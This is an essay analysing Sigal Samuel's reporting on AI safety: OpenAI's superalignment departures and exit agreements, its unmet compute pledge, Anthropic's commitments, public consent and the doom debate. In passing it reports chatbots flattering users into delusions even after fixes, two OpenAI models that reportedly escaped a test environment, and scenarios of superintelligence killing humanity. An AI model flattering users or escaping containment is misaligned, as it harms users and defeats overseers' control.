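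Other departures were hard to explain. OpenAI had fired two members of the superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. DailyAI's *OpenAI’s superalignment meltdown* noted that the company gave no evidence, and that insiders suspected it had targeted them because they were Sutskever's allies. William Saunders, another member, had resigned in February without giving a reason. When he announced it on the EA Forum, under the name William_S, a reader guessed that he was under a non-disclosure agreement. Kokotajlo could not tell Samuel everything because he was still under a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

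He said more the following month, as an organiser of a group of OpenAI whistleblowers, but gave few specifics. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only concrete complaint in the accompanying news report was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Samuel had therefore found good evidence that insiders no longer trusted Altman, but much less evidence of specific acts that had endangered anyone.

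### Piper's report and Altman's response

Samuel explained that departing staff had to sign agreements with non-disparagement provisions, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused would lose their equity, which could be worth millions of dollars. This helped explain why she had to rely so heavily on anonymous sources.

Her colleague Kelsey Piper published a separate investigation of these agreements on the same day, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). People easily confuse the two reports because both appeared in Future Perfect and concerned the superalignment team's collapse, and later coverage often credited only "Vox". Piper had seen the exit agreement. It barred signers from criticizing OpenAI for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it.

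Under their joining papers, OpenAI employees had to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, a form of profit share that OpenAI used instead of ordinary stock. A general release normally just waives legal claims, but the document departing employees received also contained the secrecy and non-disparagement terms. Even those who signed could sell their units only at events run by OpenAI, which could refuse to let them take part.

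It is unclear whether a court would have upheld this. One LessWrong commenter argued that if OpenAI could put any terms it liked into the release, employees had in effect agreed to whatever it chose, and if it could not, the threat was mostly a bluff. Someone on the EA Forum suggested that departing employees could have a lawyer write an ordinary release and sign that instead. That might have worked for someone with a good lawyer and steady nerves, but people with millions of dollars at stake can be silenced even by a bluff.

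After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity (equity an employee had already earned) and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

Altman responded publicly on Saturday 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and said that he hadn't known about it but should have, and that he was genuinely embarrassed. He said OpenAI was already changing the paperwork and that former employees who were worried could contact him.

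Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back any equity was weaker than it sounded. A person close to the company told Piper that, as far as they knew, nobody before Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so OpenAI had had little occasion to carry out the threat. Altman's word "potential" was also milder than the contract, under which the units "shall be cancelled". The reporting still had an effect, and by June OpenAI had said it was removing some of the harshest language, according to Platformer.

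Later in May, Vox Media, which owns Vox, announced a content deal with OpenAI. Samuel's and Piper's articles, both critical of OpenAI, had already appeared. The deal is more relevant to judging Vox's later coverage of OpenAI, because Vox's owner then had a financial interest in the company.

### The missing computing power

Samuel wrote that the 20 percent of computing power promised to the safety team was already a small share, and worried that OpenAI would now give it to other teams. Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team had never received it, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI routinely refused the team leaders' requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets, and the team had to give up its more ambitious ideas.

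The promise was vague from the beginning. OpenAI had offered 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the share. The offer might have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Another LessWrong commenter observed that the pledge was also smaller than it looked, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25 percent of the total four years later.

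Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in 2026, reported that the team's actual share of computing power was around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. On the loosest reading of the promise, under which most of the computing power would arrive in the fourth year, OpenAI could have said it was still on schedule. But it disbanded the team after ten months.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. If that source is right, the shortage cannot have been only a punishment for Sutskever's vote. Kahn's reporting conflicts with a detail in Samuel's article, which the LessWrong discussion cited as saying that Sutskever had kept working remotely after November. Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it.

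Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had replied to Leike over the weekend. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) described their statement as a public reaffirmation of their commitment to safety. The two wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy. They promised rigorous testing, said practical experience would guide them, and added that it was fine if safety work delayed releases. They did not answer Leike's complaint about computing power.

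### From the technology to the people building it

Samuel's 2023 article was mostly about the technology, but in 2024 she was reporting on whether the people in charge would keep their word. This matters for slowing AI because a company that slows down voluntarily has to keep a promise when breaking it would be profitable.

The computing pledge was a fairly easy test of this. OpenAI chose the amount itself, announced it publicly and could have met it without stopping any product. A promise to pause a valuable model while competitors carried on would be much harder to keep. The episode is therefore a good reason to prefer binding rules, with outside inspectors, to assurances from executives, such as Altman and Brockman's statement that they would accept delayed releases.

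Samuel's reporting is weaker evidence for slowing the whole industry. Someone who concluded only that Altman was untrustworthy might want to replace him or move to a company with better leaders. The reporting supports a general slowdown only if the same commercial pressure would weaken other companies' promises too. She later made that argument about Anthropic.

The reporting also fits the concern about silenced critics that she had taken from Carla Cremer in 2022. In both effective altruism and OpenAI, the people best placed to criticise a small, powerful group had a financial reason to say nothing, which at OpenAI was written into a contract.

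### How readers responded

Few people discussed Samuel's article on its own. A LessWrong commenter who linked to it said it "seems quite good", and a short overview of the departures on the EA Forum highlighted her quotation from Kokotajlo. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted her at length in a roundup of the events, using her account of lost trust to explain why so many safety staff had left. Some retellings overstated her claim. Samuel had written that the reason for the departures "may" lie in distrust of Altman, but Giant Freakin Robot's *OpenAI Safety Employees Leaving Company, We’re Sure That’s A Good Thing* called it "the real reason".

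The resignations themselves and the exit agreements drew much more reaction. On LessWrong, one commenter called the departures good news because they exposed the superalignment team as "safety-washing", a show of caution for the public. Another thought OpenAI contained rival factions, one of which sincerely cared about safety and lost. The first replied that the difference hardly mattered if the winning faction could shut down the work whenever it liked. But it matters for what to do next, because if the safety faction lost a real contest, stronger boards or laws might have changed the result.

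EA Forum readers were warmest about Kokotajlo. One called his refusal to sign "genuinely heroic" while remaining sceptical that AI takeover was a significant risk. Another concluded, more gloomily, that technical safety research is of little use if the companies won't make the sacrifices needed to apply it. A third admitted to having trusted OpenAI "to an unreasonable degree" until that week.

Mowshowitz thought the whole pattern was quite bad, and worse than the two resignations alone, which personal fallout from the board fight might have explained. Some of his evidence was shaky. He asked three chatbots to name the ten people who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on AGI safety, and found that on average more than 70 percent had left. But when a reader asked one of the chatbots a similar question about people who had advanced the company's capabilities, 60 percent of those had left too,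 a difference of about one person in a list of ten.

Mowshowitz also answered people who argued that the researchers could not really believe humanity was in danger, or they would have broken their agreements and said so. He replied that they feared how OpenAI would handle AGI later, at a date nobody could predict. An employee with that fear has no single moment to speak out and a lot to lose by doing it early. This is also the most sensible reading of what Samuel's sources told her, since none of them described an imminent disaster.

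*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, a Lawfare article by the legal scholar Salib (2024), responded to the resignations rather than to Samuel's article, though it used Kokotajlo's words about losing trust. Salib argued that OpenAI had the best models, talent and resources for safety research, so people who sincerely feared AI would leave only if the company had abandoned that work. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

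Salib was too quick to conclude that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or all those who left were delusional. A researcher might leave because another laboratory offered more computing power, and Sutskever had an obvious personal reason to leave after trying to remove his boss. Salib's point about timing is harder to answer. In July 2023, OpenAI had described superintelligence as a possible threat to human existence, and ten months was very little time to decide that it no longer needed a team devoted to the problem.

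The departures continued over the summer. In August Kokotajlo, a former employee and by then one of OpenAI's best-known critics, told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

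## August 2024 to 2026: company incentives, public consent and the dispute over AI doom

OpenAI's treatment of its safety team left open whether a company with more careful leaders would keep its promises. Anthropic was the obvious test, since its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and it presented itself as the lab most worried about AI's dangers. In August 2024, Samuel argued in *It's Practically Impossible to Run a Big AI Company Ethically* that even Anthropic could not resist the pressures on every large AI company.

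### Why she expected Anthropic to give way

Samuel described pressure on AI companies to keep building and releasing models, to collect everyone's data, and to raise as much money as possible. These pressures reinforce one another. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. Investors pay for it only if they see a path to huge profits, and a company that releases late may never make those profits. Amy Webb, a futurist who runs the Future Today Institute, told Samuel she didn't think any company could advance the state of the art while truly putting ethics and safety first.

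Much of the evidence came from that summer. Anthropic was asking California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, so that the state would mostly act after a disaster rather than before one. Website owners complained about the program Anthropic used to copy their pages, and the repair site iFixit said the program had hit its servers a million times in a day. Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Samuel also cited a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers warned that competition would push companies to release large models before anyone knew what they could do.

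Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the law should concentrate on companies that cause actual catastrophes. It also said its web crawler obeyed websites' instructions to stay out. To limit investors' influence, it had set up a trust, whose members own no shares, to choose part of its board. Its main defence was its founders' older belief that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that safety researchers therefore needed an institution that could build such systems.

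The complaints about data are the weakest part of Samuel's case, because a company can be inconsiderate to website owners and still refuse to release a dangerous model. The lobbying is better evidence, since a company that cannot slow down alone because of its rivals ought to welcome a law that binds them too. But Anthropic did not oppose the California bill outright. Later in August, after legislators had narrowed it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

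Samuel concluded that government must change the incentives for the whole industry. She was mostly comparing Anthropic with its own promises, so one online reader missed her point in objecting that ethics is too subjective for anyone to call a company unethical.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded the article as a course reading. It said the article shows why voluntary corporate governance alone cannot solve coordination problems, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down but none will do it first. BlueDot's claim is more modest than Samuel's headline and better supported, because a company that keeps going for fear of a more reckless rival may be acting ethically.

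### Which promises Anthropic kept

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. It argued that if careful companies stopped while careless ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. This is close to what Samuel had predicted, and it follows the logic of Katja Grace's model of a race against a rival who builds regardless. Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than breaking it in secret, but anyone who had relied on the promise lost the same protection either way.

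Anthropic kept a different limit. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* covers the company's refusal to let the US military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The dispute shows that an AI company can sometimes put a principle ahead of a customer. It also poses a problem for Samuel's proposal that government reward restraint, since in this case the government punished a company for it.

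In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. They can tell the public about a danger but cannot stop a model's training. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. This arrangement partly addresses a problem Samuel and Kelsey Piper had found at OpenAI, where the people who knew most had signed away their right to speak.

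Some of Anthropic's employees were already speaking freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a public warning about the companies' conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees backed some of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It is hard to imagine an OpenAI employee writing that in early 2024. Anthropic continued to build more powerful models despite these warnings.

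Samuel's thesis fits this record best where keeping a promise would make a company fall behind its competitors. Anthropic could admit inspectors, tolerate outspoken staff and lose a military customer and still compete with OpenAI, but it could not keep competing if it paused alone. Many people in the industry had come to a similar view by July 2026. That month, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

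### Permission to build AGI

In autumn 2024 Samuel took up the question of whether companies have any right to build AGI without asking the public, which better regulation of those companies doesn't settle. In 2022 she had complained that a few donors and philosophers were making decisions for everyone. She now made the same complaint about Sam Altman and his competitors, and quoted a Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all."

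Defenders of the companies say the public has already consented by using the products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. Samuel replied that consent has to be informed and free. Few users know how much energy these systems consume, for instance, and many people adopt a technology because they fear falling behind at work. She said she herself stayed on the social network X only because journalists were expected to be there.

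Later events support her point about what the public knew. In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. People who didn't know about these estimates could hardly have accepted the risk by using a chatbot.

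Samuel added that even real consent to a chatbot would not be consent to AGI. She was enthusiastic about narrow AI, meaning systems for a specific task, and praised the one that predicts the shapes of proteins. The distinction between narrow AI and AGI is clear for protein folding but much less clear for the products people use most, because the same general model may translate a letter, write software and bring its maker closer to AGI. If the public wants the first two and not the third, somebody has to limit how capable the model may become, and Samuel did not propose a limit.

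Another objection is that the public knows too little to guide inventors. Samuel agreed that voters should not settle the details of AI policy, but she thought they could say whether government should enforce safety standards before a catastrophe, or whether some kinds of AI should not exist. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, had told her that voters are the right people to ask about the direction of society, but not about technical solutions.

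This is hard to reconcile with her reply about ChatGPT. If people know too little for their use of AI to count as consent, a poll in which the same people reject AGI is also weaker evidence than it seems. Her best defence is that a refusal doesn't need to be as well informed as consent. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent to operate but doesn't need an informed refusal to leave the patient alone. That defence works only if not building AGI leaves people alone, and someone with an incurable disease might disagree because AGI could help find a cure.

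Samuel answered the claim that nobody can stop innovation by repeating some of her 2023 examples, such as human cloning, and adding treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and outer space. The treaties show that governments can restrain a technology, though not perfectly, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme. They are poorer examples of public consent, because diplomats negotiated them without a worldwide vote.

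She was also vague about what would count as permission. Her evidence was mostly American polling, yet AGI would affect 8 billion people. In 2022 she had favoured citizens' assemblies, which would at least give participants time to learn about the subject before deciding.

### Two worldviews about doom

The argument about consent matters most if AGI is extremely dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, are almost certain that it is. Yudkowsky has put the odds that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent, and Soares told Samuel his were above 95 percent. They want all efforts to build a superintelligence stopped, even if that means bombing data centres.

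The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead see AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that a model's test scores often exaggerate its usefulness, and that people adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Society would therefore have time to adapt.

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Samuel found each side convincing in turn, and compared the experience to the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck. She can usually judge which of two rival arguments is stronger, but here she could barely keep both in mind. She took that as a sign that she was comparing whole worldviews. In her account, a worldview combines basic assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction and values. Because these parts support one another, a reader can easily miss a faulty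 one.

One of her examples is chatbot flattery, which is consistent with both views and so doesn't settle who is right. Companies grow a language model from vast amounts of text rather than assembling it from parts they understand, and nobody can fully explain the result. Some chatbots flattered users so much that they encouraged delusions, and kept flattering them after the companies had tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a warning that nobody will be able to control a much smarter system. Someone who thinks AI is normal technology can see it as a serious product defect, like the faulty brakes of early cars.

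Samuel also looked for hidden values. Yudkowsky told her that superintelligence, once somebody works out how to build it safely, is humanity's only way to colonise the galaxies. In 2022 she had put that kind of future at the end of the line to Crazy Town. The case for doom doesn't depend on wanting that future, because a person with no interest in space can still believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. Rejecting Yudkowsky's hopes for the galaxies therefore removes a reason to build superintelligence one day, but it doesn't weaken the case for stopping now.

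The headline is unfair to the book. Samuel herself called many of its arguments "alarmingly compelling", and a worldview can contain good arguments and be true. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer in advance.

### Harm that builds up gradually

Samuel ended up choosing neither side. An editor's note from Vox said that, in her view, the best way to look at AI "may be something else entirely". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, develops one alternative in detail in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls the usual scenario, in which an advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe, "decisive" risk. In "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions build on one another. AI might weaken trust, economies and political institutions over many years, until society can no longer recover from a shock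 it would once have survived.

Samuel's preference for this account is an inference, but the account fits her other work. In 2023 she treated Amazon's biased hiring program as a small example of the alignment problem, and accumulative risk is a reason to take such failures seriously even if no superintelligence ever rebels. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model of how humanity might survive AI, arguing that the model leaves out some of the ways AI could threaten our existence.

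Samuel's support for slowing AI never depended on near-certain doom, since most researchers in the survey she cited in 2023 gave far lower odds. But her doubts about Yudkowsky's odds affect how long a delay she can justify. If advanced AI would end all deaths, it would be worth it for people now alive to wait 127 years to eliminate a 95 percent risk of extinction, but less than seven years to eliminate a 5 percent risk.

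Accumulative risk also changes the purpose of a slowdown. A ban on training stronger models would not prevent harm from models already in use, and extra time would help only if governments used it to repair what AI was damaging. The case is therefore stronger for regulating everyday uses and for the gradual progress that Ajeya Cotra recommended to Samuel in 2023 than for a complete halt.

Neither camp seems to have replied to Samuel at any length, although people on both sides were having similar arguments. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that nobody could test the claims of Yudkowsky and Soares. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human jobs, so they had a stake in the dispute. Their criticism goes further than Samuel's, since a worldview can still make testable predictions.

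From the opposite direction, the post *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of claiming only to state a worldview and then defending particular claims anyway. Samuel's approach carries a similar risk, because people who call their position a worldview can present every disagreement as a difference of outlook and never admit to a mistake. The two OpenAI models that reportedly escaped a closed test environment in 2026, for example, are evidence against the calmer forms of the normal-technology view, though they don't establish a 99.5 percent chance of AI doom.

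### Whether to build a safe superintelligence

Late in 2025 Samuel asked whether people should build a superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe. In *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*, she retold a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer uses miracles and a voice from heaven to prove he is right about a legal question. Rabbi Yoshua answers that the law is "not in heaven", and the majority overrules God. Samuel asked the rabbis' modern namesakes, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, about the story.

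Yudkowsky largely sided with the voice. He wanted an AI to work out what every living person would want if they knew everything the AI knew, and then act on it. He was broadly comfortable with letting it decide whether to drop a bomb, if 80 percent of humanity would want this fairly consistently. Samuel worried about the other 20 percent, 1.6 billion people who would have no court to appeal to and nowhere else to go. Bengio refused to give up his free will even to a godlike intelligence, because human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason.

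The philosopher Ruth Chang gave Samuel a more precise objection. She argued that some choices have no best answer, such as a woman's choice between becoming a nun and becoming a mother when she wants both. People become who they are partly by making such choices, and would lose the skill of making them if machines chose instead. Chang thinks an AI should recognise a hard choice and hand it back to humans.

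Chang's proposal addresses much of Samuel's concern, which suggests that Samuel's real objection is to an AI that governs people. Most of that objection wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that cured diseases and had no role in politics. Samuel doesn't compare the loss of human choice with the lives such a machine might save.

Still, the essay goes further than her 2023 case for slowing down, which valued extra time because people could use it to make AI safe. She now suggests that safety would not be enough. She cited a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Someone who chose the first answer might be happy with Yudkowsky's safe machine, so we cannot tell from the combined total how many people share Samuel's deeper objection. The poll's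 wording also deserves a close look because the institute campaigns against superintelligence.

### Her articles in 2026

In Future Perfect's *Claude has an 80-page “soul document”* (January 2026), Samuel returned to the question of who decides. She interviewed Amanda Askell, the philosopher who wrote most of the document that sets out Claude's character, and asked whether Askell should have the right to shape the values of a chatbot with millions of users. Askell wanted Claude to develop good judgment as well as follow rules, which gives even more influence to whoever decides what good judgment is. Samuel disclosed that one of Future Perfect's funders, the BEMC Foundation, gets most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic. According to Vox, the foundation has no say over its articles.

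In May she wrote about "AI successionists", who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. The subtitle of Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a new humanism before the successionists win. On The Gray Area, she and host Sean Illing discussed how the movement borrows from old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. In 2022 she had worried about people who would risk humanity's survival to reach a utopia. A successionist might not see humanity's disappearance as a loss, and better safety research would not settle that disagreement.
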